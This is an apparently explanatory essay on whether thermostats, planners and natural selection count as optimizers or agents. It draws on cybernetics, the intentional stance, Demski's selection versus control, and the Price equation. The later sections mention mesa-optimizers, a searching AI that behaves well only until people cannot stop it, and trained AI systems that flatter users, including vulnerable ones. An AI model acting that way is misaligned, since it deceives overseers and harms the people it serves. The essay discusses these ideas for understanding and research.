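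The thermostat follows the same rule in all these cases, and the rule uses only one reading and one setting. Nothing in it represents the window, the weather or the effect of the switch, so the thermostat has no model of its surroundings. It also never tries an alternative or predicts the result of one. A different device could try the switch in both positions for an hour each and keep the better one. In the miswired house, this device would record a fall of 4.4 degrees with the unit on and about 1 degree with it off, so it would leave the unit off. Although it searches only two options, its room ends up 30 degrees warmer than the thermostat's.

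### Purpose as feedback

Comparisons between thermostats and living things are older than AI. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) finds them in the work of the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry and the psychologist Clark Hull in the first half of the twentieth century. The best-known argument of this kind came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior in terms of systems that use feedback to close a gap.

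Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behavior by an object's inputs and outputs alone. Behavior is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behavior is *purposeful* if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A gun has no purpose of its own, since someone can fire it at random. Purposeful behavior is *teleological* if the remaining error controls it along the way, as in a torpedo that steers toward its target. They called this control negative feedback, because signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A snake's strike is not teleological, because it is too fast for new information to change its course.

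Thermostats do not appear in the essay, but a heating system with a thermostat fits its description of teleological behavior. The difference between the measured temperature and the dial setting controls the heat supply. The system is among the simplest examples because it reacts only to the present temperature, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be.

This way of thinking also led to a medical hypothesis. A machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot, correct in the opposite direction and overshoot by more. According to Nahas, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness has this effect on people, and Rosenblueth named purpose tremor, which often follows an injury to the brain's cerebellum. A patient who tries to drink from a glass of water swings it wider and wider until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's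 main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed an objection to the essay, a reply and a rejoinder in a single issue. In the objection, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the Brown University philosopher Taylor (1950) noted that under the essay's definition, a static object shows "behavior" whenever other things move around it. He also thought it hard to identify the goal of a machine's movements without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

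In the miswired house, the room approaches −25 degrees and stays there, so if the goal is the final condition that the system reaches, the goal is −25. Most people would say that the goal is still 20 and the system is failing to reach it, but they would say this because a person set the dial to 20. A defender of Wiener's view could reply that the miswired system has no purpose, since its feedback is no longer negative. In that case the purpose belongs to the whole loop, and an installer can remove that purpose without touching the thermostat.

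In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to a critic of their earlier paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked readers to picture a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked whether it would make an important difference to an analysis of the car's behavior if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that purpose requires a human driver, though somebody would still have had to build the controls and choose the target.

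Nahas notes that they also widened their classification to include passive objects with a purpose, such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943 they had used a roulette wheel as their example of a machine designed to have no purpose. The change made their position harder to defend, because a compass needle just goes where the Earth's magnetic field pulls it.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Like the ball in a valley, a marble in a bowl keeps returning to the bottom, so it passes the usual behavioral tests for having a goal, although hardly anyone thinks it has one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the balance between what disturbs the system and what restores it depend on the system's own structure and not just on the laws of nature. His example was the governor of a steam engine,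 which stops regulating the speed if someone disconnects it. Bedau replied that the marble passes this test too, because it stops returning to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl.

Heated rooms raise the same problem. With the heater off, the room returns to 5 degrees from any starting temperature, and with the heater stuck on, it returns to 35. A room with a thermostat behaves differently only when the weather changes. If the temperature outside falls to 0, the unheated room goes to 0 and the overheated one to 30, but the room with the thermostat stays at 20. Holding an outcome steady when outside conditions change is still not enough to show that something has a goal. A bucket of ice and water, which nobody would say is trying to do anything, stays at 0 degrees in a warm room or a freezing one until the ice has melted or the water has frozen.

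Bedau traced the failure of such definitions to their attempt to leave values out. In a heated house, the values presumably belong to the people who live there. Nahas similarly argues that an artifact has a purpose only because some agent made it or uses it. Ferreira (2026) makes a related complaint in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory of AI assistants that act without waiting for a request. Ferreira grants that cybernetics, the field that grew out of the 1943 essay, made purpose something engineers could build, but argues that feedback explains only how a system pursues a target once the target is active, not how one of several possible targets comes to matter.

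### A thermostat's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attributed beliefs to thermostats. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes.

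McCarthy distinguished between when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something and when it is useful. It is legitimate if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly being provocative. But because a thermostat is so simple, it shows clearly what attributing a belief involves. He later compared leaving out the easy cases to starting the number system at two because nobody needs numbers to count one thing or none.

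He found this useful in his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The actual fault was a stuck valve, which meant that a controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water and couldn't. Thinking in terms of beliefs and attempts gave him a short list of places to look. It also helps with the miswired house, where the thermostat correctly "believes" that the room is too cold, so a repairer should check what happens after it sends its signal.

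He also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace had been cut. He wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, since this would help whoever has to repair it. Talking about beliefs had another advantage, he thought, because the same three beliefs and one goal describe all thermostats, even though they measure and represent temperature by different mechanisms.

In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called the claim about thermostats his "all-time favourite" among exaggerated claims for computers. He had asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the three. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage. His own view of machines rests on the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produces answers that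 convince Chinese speakers. Searle argued that the person understands nothing of the conversation, and that a computer running a program understands no more than the person does.

Searle's joke works because it is strange to suppose that a thermostat understands what "too cold" means. McCarthy did not suppose this, and wrote that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. So they mostly disagree about whether a belief requires understanding, or only a state that people can usefully describe as a belief. This matters for optimization only if an optimizer must have beliefs. If it must, and if beliefs require understanding, Searle's argument would rule out chess programs as optimizers, as well as thermostats.

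### The simplest case for the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, like McCarthy, judged talk of beliefs and goals by its usefulness. He distinguished between predicting what a thing will do from the laws of physics and knowledge of its construction, which he called the *physical stance*, and predicting it by treating the thing as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its choices, which he called the *intentional stance*. According to *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance.

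Orseau and colleagues explain this by comparing descriptions. One can describe a thermostat as a device that starts heating whenever the room is colder than the setting, or as an agent that tries to keep the room close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple, which puts the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent. A falling stone is clearly a device. Anyone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict its path more directly. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well even without looking ahead, is clearly an agent by this standard. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win" is very short.

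They turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer begins with even odds that a system is a device or an agent, then watches what it does. Let M_d be the probability of that behavior averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g the same average over agents with various goals. Then:

probability that the system is an agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In one version, the average gives simpler candidates more weight, halving a candidate's weight for each extra bit in its description. Suppose one goal and one device both predict a system's behavior perfectly, and no other candidate comes close. If their descriptions are equally long, the system is an agent with probability 1/2. If the goal's description is 5 bits shorter, the odds that the system is an agent are 32 to 1, or about 97 percent.

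To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Modeled as an agent, the triangle has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. Modeled as a device, it follows a table that lists a move for each of 24 situations, defined by what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 4²⁴ such tables, so specifying one takes 48 bits, while specifying a goal takes only 2. A suitable table could make the triangle follow the walls, while a direct route to a balloon suggests a goal. The method classified some paths as the work of a device and others as the work of an agent.

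For a thermostat, the result depends heavily on the observer's language. If both descriptions predict every reading equally well, watching for longer won't favor either one. Making the agent description one bit shorter than the other raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and a language with a short expression for "keep close to" might do that. For AlphaGo, the two descriptions differ so much in length that a few bits hardly matter.

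Orseau and colleagues discuss a related difficulty. In a sufficiently general language, a device can include a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so a description as a device never has to be much longer than a description as an agent. They suggest also penalizing devices for computation time. But their method doesn't penalize agents for the time spent planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they propose to compensate by increasing the penalty on goals. The thermostat is a close case, so adjustments like these could easily determine whether it counts as an agent or a device.

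In the miswired house, the device description still predicts when the thermostat will close its switch, but the agent description fails, because a system that wanted the room near 20 degrees and knew about the wiring would leave the cooling unit off. An observer could make the agent description fit by adding that the thermostat mistakenly believes the unit is a heater. But if observers may add whatever false beliefs they need, they can attribute a goal to anything.

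McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a version of this. In their framework, an observer attributes to a system both a goal and beliefs about its environment, and the attribution is permissible if the system's behavior is the best way to reach that goal given those beliefs. They found that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. They also report that researchers have long disagreed over whether thermostats are agents or only behave as if they were. McGregor and colleagues do not take sides, but they think a theory of agency should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent even if the skeptics are right. Excluding thermostats requires a stricter test than whether some set of goals and beliefs fits their behavior.

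### What if the heater cooled?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed such a test in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a company that sets a price to maximize its profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The company would change its price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider. They criticize the method of Orseau and colleagues because it looks only at what a system actually does, so it might classify such a rock as an agent.

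The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will then switch to going left, which shows that it was going right *because* of the cheese.

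The change to the ice reverses the usual effect of the mouse's choice, much as the wiring mistake reverses the effect of the thermostat's signal. Kenton and colleagues use the same wiring change to classify the thermostat. If someone alters a heater so that it cools, an existing thermostat will behave as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

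Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about many AI systems. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and developers usually fix its policy after training. The fixed policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining would produce a different policy. So the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't. They see this as an insight, not just an inconvenience of their definition, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

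The test makes Taylor's complaint more precise. He suspected that human purposes lay behind every machine's goal, and we can check for them by considering whether the designers would have built the machine differently. But the test doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a bottle cap. On its own, a cap doesn't adapt if the neck of the bottle is wider, and neither does a thermostat if the heater cools. If we include the designers, both pass, because people who knew about the wider neck would have made a wider cap. The test doesn't take account of feedback, which is the one thing a thermostat has and a cap lacks.

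Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what it could find out. Humans count because someone can tell them that the effects of their actions have changed, and Kenton and colleagues require only that this information reach them in a suitable form. A standard thermostat has no way to receive it. The device that tries both positions of the switch can get it by measuring the effect of each, so it would count as an agent without any help from its designers.

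### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argued that researchers use "optimization" for two kinds of process. A *selection process* tries many candidates, evaluates each one, and keeps the best. Early failures don't matter because only the final choice counts. A *control process* acts in the world and gets only one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to steer but cannot fly ten paths and choose the best. Every turn affects both the result and the options that remain. The thermostat is also a control process, because it cannot go back in time and heat the room differently.

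The distinction affects how well Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power works. For a selection process, one can compare the final choice with a candidate drawn at random from the same list. A controller has no list, so an observer has to decide what might have happened instead and use that as the baseline. Suppose the room with the thermostat is within a degree of 20 at noon. If the baseline is a heater that stays off, the room would be at 5 degrees, with no chance of being near 20, so the thermostat's score is infinite. If the baseline is a heater turned on or off by a coin toss every hour, this room happens to average 20 degrees, and about 22 percent of readings would fall within a degree of that. The thermostat then scores about 2 bits, and neither baseline is clearly right.

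Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to search internally for options that score well, so it covers selection but not control, which depends on how well something works, whatever is inside it. Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps but doubted that the definition should exclude every controller that doesn't search. Such a controller might push powerfully toward an outcome its developers never wanted. It probably wouldn't plan to behave well only until people could no longer stop it, which is one reason to worry about systems that search, but it could still be severely misaligned. Demski suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and things that set up complicated feedback loops a high one.

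Excluding the thermostat from the internal-search definition looks odd when we compare it with a planner in the same worked example. The planner contains the equation for the room's temperature. Every hour it calculates the next temperature with the heater on and with it off, and chooses whichever is closer to 20 degrees. This is a small search with an explicit objective, so the planner is an optimizer under the definition. But the heater-on option is closer exactly when the room is below 20 degrees, so the planner and the thermostat switch the heater at the same moments and produce identical temperatures. If someone miswires the house, the planner's equation is wrong, and the planner will also drive the room to −25.

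One argument for the definition is that the planner is much easier to correct. If someone changes the +3 in its equation to −3, it will immediately run the cooling unit in a hot room and leave it off in a cold one. An ordinary thermostat can't store that information, so someone would have to change the rule itself. Demski distinguished two ways to judge a controller that searches internally, by how well it picks options according to its model and by how well things turn out in the world. In the miswired house, the planner chooses perfectly according to its model but gets a terrible result.

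Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, distinguish the thermostat from something like this planner. They require an agent to be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. Their example is a person weighing the exercise of walking to campus against the chance of rain. They cite a classification of AI agents in which the thermostat is a standard example of the lowest type, the "simple reflex agent", which responds to what it senses by fixed rules. They set this type aside because they are interested in the agency people show when they deliberate. The planner evaluates alternatives and acts on the result, and it would meet all three conditions if it could also work out its equation from experience.

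Adlam and colleagues use a definition of agency that excludes thermostats, which suits their subject. They argue that deliberation requires copying one's model of the world once for each option, and that quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown quantum states. A thermostat never deliberates, so counting it as an agent would have made their conclusion false or at least much harder to reach. They acknowledge that other fields may need other concepts of agency. Someone who wants to know whether a machine will keep pushing toward a result after a disturbance has little reason to adopt theirs.

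Demski also tried to define the difference between selection and control, but didn't fully succeed. One proposed criterion, that selection gets perfect feedback on every option, fails because many search algorithms work with noisy evaluations, and a thermostat with a flawless thermometer would still be a controller. Another, that trying one option in selection doesn't affect how good the others are, fails for a gambler choosing among several slot machines. The machines stay the same after each pull, but Demski counts this as control because the gambler keeps every win and loss, so each trial matters in itself.

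The best proposed distinction was that selection happens "offline", where only the end result counts, and control happens "online", where every step does. Demski was still not satisfied, and wondered whether selection and control are different kinds of object or just different ways of analyzing one. The counterexample was evolution by natural selection, which is obviously a selection process, but whose trials take place on living organisms, in the same world where the results count.

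## Evolution: searching without a written goal

Evolution by natural selection tries out a vast number of candidates, but nothing in nature records the standard by which they succeed or fail. Someone who decided that a thermostat is not an optimizer because it never searches has to decide whether evolution is one, since it searches but has no target set in advance, as a thermostat has on its dial.

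*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses squirrels to explain how this works. Many early squirrels starved in winter, before they could mate in the spring. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts starved a little less often. Their young tended to inherit the instinct, so hoarders made up a larger share of the next generation. Mutation gave some squirrels a stronger instinct, and they did even better. After many generations, squirrels hoarded compulsively.

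This process needs squirrels that differ (variation), young that resemble their parents (inheritance), and a trait that affects how many surviving young a squirrel leaves (differential reproduction). If all the squirrels were identical, a hard winter would reduce their numbers without changing what they are like. If the young did not resemble their parents, each generation would start again from the same mixture. If hoarders left as many surviving young on average as other squirrels, their share of the population would change only by chance. Nothing in this process compares a squirrel with a description of a good squirrel.

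### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a short equation for this kind of change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let z be any measurable trait of a parent, and let Δz be the difference between its offspring's trait and its own. Let w be the parent's relative fitness, meaning its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one. Then:

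change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The first term is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Gardner calls this term *selection*. The second term, *transmission*, is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, giving more weight to parents that leave more offspring.

Suppose half the squirrels are hoarders with a fitness of 1.2, and the other half, which don't hoard, have a fitness of 0.8. Let z be 1 for hoarders and 0 for the others, so the average of z is the share of hoarders. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the young are exactly like their parents, the transmission term is zero, and the share of hoarders rises from 50 to 60 percent. If the two types keep leaving young in the same ratio, hoarders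 will make up 69 percent of the generation after that, and 98 percent after ten generations.

Now suppose one in ten of the hoarders' young lack the instinct. The selection term is still 0.1, but the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, so the share of hoarders rises only to 54 percent.

In this calculation, fitness is a ratio that a biologist works out afterwards by counting descendants. No squirrel, gene or forest has to compute it. When Gardner calls fitness the "target of selection", this means only that a trait's association with fitness drives the change.

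Because the equation follows from definitions, it can't predict which squirrels will do well. Some critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this explanation is very useful to a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. He thinks people can likewise learn from the equation what selection is, in biology and outside it.

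Price's definition of selection is too general to distinguish a search from a filter. Suppose half the stones on a beach are hard and half are soft, and storms grind half of the soft ones into sand. If each surviving stone counts as its own offspring, hardness covaries with fitness, and the share of hard stones rises from 50 to 67 percent. This meets the definition, but the hardest stone was there before the first storm. In squirrels, mutation keeps adding new variants to families that have already done well, so after enough generations some squirrels will hoard better than any squirrel did at the start. If evolution is a search, it is because improvements accumulate in this way.

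### How selection can lower average fitness

Selection doesn't always make a population better off. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each one inherits whether it cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because an animal does better if it defects, whatever its partner does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

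If the types are equally common, a cooperator has 1.5 offspring on average and a defector has 3, for an overall average of 2.25. Defectors therefore spread, and every animal becomes more likely to meet one.

| Generation | Share of defectors | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.53 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
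| 3 | 94% | 0.19 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Eventually | close to 100% | close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A population of cooperators would triple in every generation, but once defectors have taken over, the population only just replaces itself. Defectors have more offspring than cooperators at every stage, yet the average number of offspring falls as they spread. Evolution does very badly here if we judge it as a way to maximize that average.

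### What evolution maximizes, if anything

A theorem by Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, seems to contradict this result. Gardner (2017) explains in *The purpose of adaptation* that, according to Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Variance can't be negative, so selection can't lower average fitness.

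The squirrels fit the theorem exactly. The variance of 1.2 and 0.8 is 0.04, and when hoarders rise to 60 percent, average fitness rises from 1 to 1.04. For the prisoner's dilemma, we have to split the change in average fitness into two parts. Suppose first that the defectors' share rises from 50 to 67 percent, but each type keeps having as many offspring as before. The average would then rise from 2.25 to 2.5, an increase of one-ninth, which is also the variance in relative fitness. But each type now has fewer offspring, because partners are more likely to defect. This lowers the average by 0.61, from 2.5 to 1.89.

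Fisher's theorem covers only the first of these changes. He called the second a "deterioration of the environment", and here the environment is the other animals. According to Gardner, biologists long misread the theorem as a claim about the total change, and many dismissed it when simple models showed that average fitness can fall. Price later showed that Fisher's mathematics was sound, but was disappointed that the theorem "does not say more".

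Gardner thinks the partial result is the important one, because it isolates the part of evolution that produces adaptation. Someone who expected each animal to behave as if it were maximizing its own number of offspring would have correctly predicted more defection, while someone who expected selection to improve the whole population would have predicted more cooperation. In his view, the models refuted the idea that adaptations serve the good of the species.

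Counting only an animal's own offspring overlooks the genes it shares with relatives. Suppose a trait makes an animal give up one offspring so that its full sibling can have three more. The siblings' relatedness is one half, so the trait gains 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 and spreads. Biologists therefore use *inclusive fitness*, which takes an animal's own reproduction, removes the effects of others' behavior on it, and adds the animal's effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Gardner concludes that organisms will appear designed to maximize this quantity, though he doesn't claim that they succeed. He argues that calculating the best possible behavior and comparing it with what animals do is a research method, and that a mismatch usually means biologists have overlooked something about the animal.

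Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, tried to give this view a firmer mathematical basis. He compared the equations for changing gene frequencies with an optimization problem in which an individual picks the available trait that gives it the highest fitness. He proved, among other links between the two, that every individual has the best available trait if and only if selection changes nothing and no other available trait could spread.

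The philosopher Samir Okasha objected that such links don't show that selection will take a population to the optimum. A standard example from genetics shows why it might not. Suppose a gene has two versions, and animals with one copy of each have a fitness of 1, while those with two copies of the same version have a fitness of 0.8. If both versions are equally common and mating is random, half the animals will be of the fittest type. Selection raises their share of the surviving parents to 56 percent, but mating returns it to half in the next generation. Average fitness stays at 0.9. The fittest type never takes over because even when two of these animals mate, on average half their offspring have two copies of the same version.

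Evolution can also move in a cycle. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take territory from blue-throated ones. Blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, but yellow-throated males can sneak into the large territories of orange-throated ones. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so the most common color changes every few years. No fixed ranking of populations could rise at every step of this cycle, because the same population would have to rank higher when it recurred. One can answer that the standard is always leaving descendants and only the way to meet it changes, just as the aim in chess is always checkmate but the best move depends on the opponent. Even then, the standard applies to individuals, and the population has no end state that it is moving toward.

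Gardner makes a strong case that the maximizing view helps predict how individuals will behave. But the defectors and the lizards show that this doesn't mean evolution steadily increases some property of the whole population.

### Is evolution an optimizer, and are organisms?

People learning about this case often confuse whether evolution is an optimizer with whether the organisms it produces optimize for fitness. The answers can differ, because a process that selects for something need not produce things that pursue it.

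The answer to the first question depends on the definition. LessWrong's *Optimization*, in a version Yudkowsky edited in May 2026, treats optimization as a viewpoint that makes some outcomes easier to predict. Someone who plays the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can predict that Carlsen will win, though not where he will move. The page calls natural selection a "naturally occurring optimizer" with an implicit preference for better replicators. Evolution does well by this test if the observer attributes the right preference to it. An observer who assumes a preference for better replicators will correctly predict that defectors will spread, but one who assumes a preference for a thriving population will not.

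Hubinger and colleagues' definition leads to a different answer, because it requires an objective explicitly represented within the system. Yet evolution is their main illustration from outside computing. They call a process that searches for a system a *base optimizer*. If the system it finds is itself an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the base optimizer's. In their illustration, evolution is the base optimizer, its objective is inclusive genetic fitness, and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. People who decide not to have children are pursuing their own objectives and may score badly on inclusive genetic fitness.

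Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny." They offered it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, an existence proof. The caveat is fair, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency. If an optimizer must contain a represented objective, evolution isn't an optimizer, so it can't strictly be a base optimizer.

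A simple change to Flint's square-root program suggests that the requirement is too strict. His program lowers the score (x² − 2)², but each step uses only the slope of that score, 4x(x² − 2). A programmer could write only the instruction to subtract 0.001 times this slope from x. The new program would produce exactly the same numbers as one that also calculated the score, but the score would not appear in it. It would be odd if removing a calculation that doesn't affect the result stopped the program from optimizing.

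One could repair the definition by accepting any objective that someone could work out from the mechanism without first observing its results. That would readmit the shortened program, and perhaps evolution, since anyone who understands reproduction can see that traits spread by leaving more copies. It would still exclude the made-up objective on which a bottle cap scores perfectly for doing whatever it does. But the definition would then depend on how easily a person can work out the objective, and Filan wanted to avoid that sort of dependence on the observer.

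The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that organisms are better described as "adaptation-executers" than as fitness-maximizers. That is, an animal carries out behaviors that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not they help now. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a real squirrel with an imaginary one that wants only to pass on its genes, and stores nuts because it has worked out that it must survive the winter to mate. The imaginary squirrel would need to understand winter, food and reproduction, while a real one needs only the urge to hide nuts. A few studies found that squirrels lose more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent.

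This is compatible with Gardner's account, because he describes what an animal appears designed for, while Tooby and Cosmides describe what goes on inside it. In the places where beavers evolved, a beaver's behavior can be very well designed for leaving descendants, even though no beaver is trying to leave any.

Some organisms can still be optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes plants but not people, because human brains search for ways to reach goals. Someone who applies it strictly could therefore say that people are optimizers, though not of fitness, and that evolution is not an optimizer.

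### Selective and predictive optimization

Raymond Douglas, who studies agency and optimization at the research group ACS, generalized this contrast in his post *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (online by May 2026). He wrote that when something is very good at achieving an outcome, either predictions about how to achieve that outcome guide its behavior, or some process selected the behavior because it had that result. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection, while a hacker who breaks into a secure system relies on prediction. Many cases involve both. Dog breeders, for example, select among puppies by predicting which ones will be useful.

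Douglas warns that people make three mistakes when they overlook how selection has shaped a behavior. They expect the behavior to keep working in new circumstances, as a plan based on a good model of the world might. They assume that somebody intended the result. And they underestimate how much searching went into the behavior, because they can't see any calculation. For example, a community may prepare a food in an elaborate way that removes a poison, without anyone knowing why they do it. Douglas suggests that people should at least estimate how much selection has shaped such a tradition before abandoning it.

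Douglas's distinction between predictive and selective processes differs from Demski's between selection and control. A chess program that compares moves is a selection process for Demski, but for Douglas it is predictive, since it chooses moves for their expected results. Douglas also counts a thing as predictive if it was made by something that makes predictions. By that rule, bottle caps and thermostats are predictive even though neither predicts anything, and evolution is the only selective process among the three puzzle cases. This sorts the cases by their history rather than by how they work. It is useful for guessing how a thing will behave in new conditions, but not for telling whether the thing contains a search.

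Readers also questioned whether the two categories are separate. One asked whether prediction is a kind of selection, in which a mind considers several hypotheses and keeps the one that fits best. Another, commenting on Douglas's post, proposed that selection is a simple form of prediction that assumes the future will be like the past. Selection works well when the environment changes slowly but fails when it changes fast.

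### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Douglas listed gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, as selective. It works like Flint's square-root program, but adjusts all of a network's internal numbers at once to reduce the network's errors.

One commenter objected that gradient descent involves no pool of candidates, no competition and no rejection. The commenter added that evolution strategies, a training method that does try random variants, has behaved differently from gradient descent when researchers used it on a language model. Another replied that evolution and gradient descent are roughly the same, since both search an enormous space through small local changes with little or no foresight, and gradient descent can be thought of as choosing among all the small steps it could take. A third suggested that training might strengthen useful circuits that a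 network contains by chance at the start, which would give a single network its own pool of candidates.

Price's equation helps to show why people disagree about whether gradient descent involves selection. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), which treats natural selection and learning with the same mathematics, uses the equation to split any change in an average into two parts. The first, selection, comes from changes in how common each type is, and is measured by the covariance between relative fitness and the trait being averaged. The second, transmission, comes from changes in the types themselves. If a developer trains a single network by gradient descent, that network is the whole population before and after each step. Its relative fitness is 1 and the covariance is zero, so all of the improvement counts as transmission and none as selection. But if the population consists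 of possible steps, or of circuits inside the network, some members gain at the expense of others, and the covariance need not be zero.

So the answer depends on what counts as a candidate. Douglas's warning applies either way, because training keeps changes that improved the results, and the finished network need not intend those results.

### Evolution as a model of AI training

The most disputed use of the evolution case is as evidence about AI. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who train an AI system resemble natural selection more than they resemble engineers, because they reward the behavior they want without knowing what structures inside the system produce it. The easiest structure for training to find may be a drive toward something that only correlated with success during training.

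Their example from human evolution is taste. Sweet food used to be nutritious, and it was much easier for genes to link sweetness to pleasure than to give people a concept of nutrition and make them care about it. Today the tastiest foods are often unhealthy. They think AI systems' habit of flattering users has a similar origin. Training often rewarded flattery, and the systems seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter users, even those at risk of psychosis, rather than a wish to help them. Like the two maze agents, a system that aimed only at approval and one that aimed at being helpful could do equally well on the same training data.

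Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend using biological analogies with care. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, they point out that natural selection has to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly. They suspect this makes AI systems less likely to develop humanlike virtues. For early humans, genuine friendliness may have been the simplest way to appear friendly, because genes couldn't encode a complete guide to deception. Gradient descent can produce many separate patterns, so it depends less on such shortcuts. They use this difference between the two processes to support the same pessimistic conclusion.

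In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that evolution didn't fail completely, since many people do want children. They reply that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks, for instance, have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a person's DNA with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and has no bad side effects. They expect many parents would be delighted for their children to have it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about genes.

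*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, disputes this use of "gene". An animal that packed extra copies of its genome into every cell would multiply its DNA but gain no fitness. Evolution spreads heritable traits, whatever carries them, so parents who want descendants like themselves want much of what natural selection favors. This is a good point against the thought experiment, at least if the new machinery passes on the same traits, but it does less to explain the sperm banks. One commenter agreed about the genes but noted that people have far more children than they would by chance, though far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as success depends largely on interpretation.

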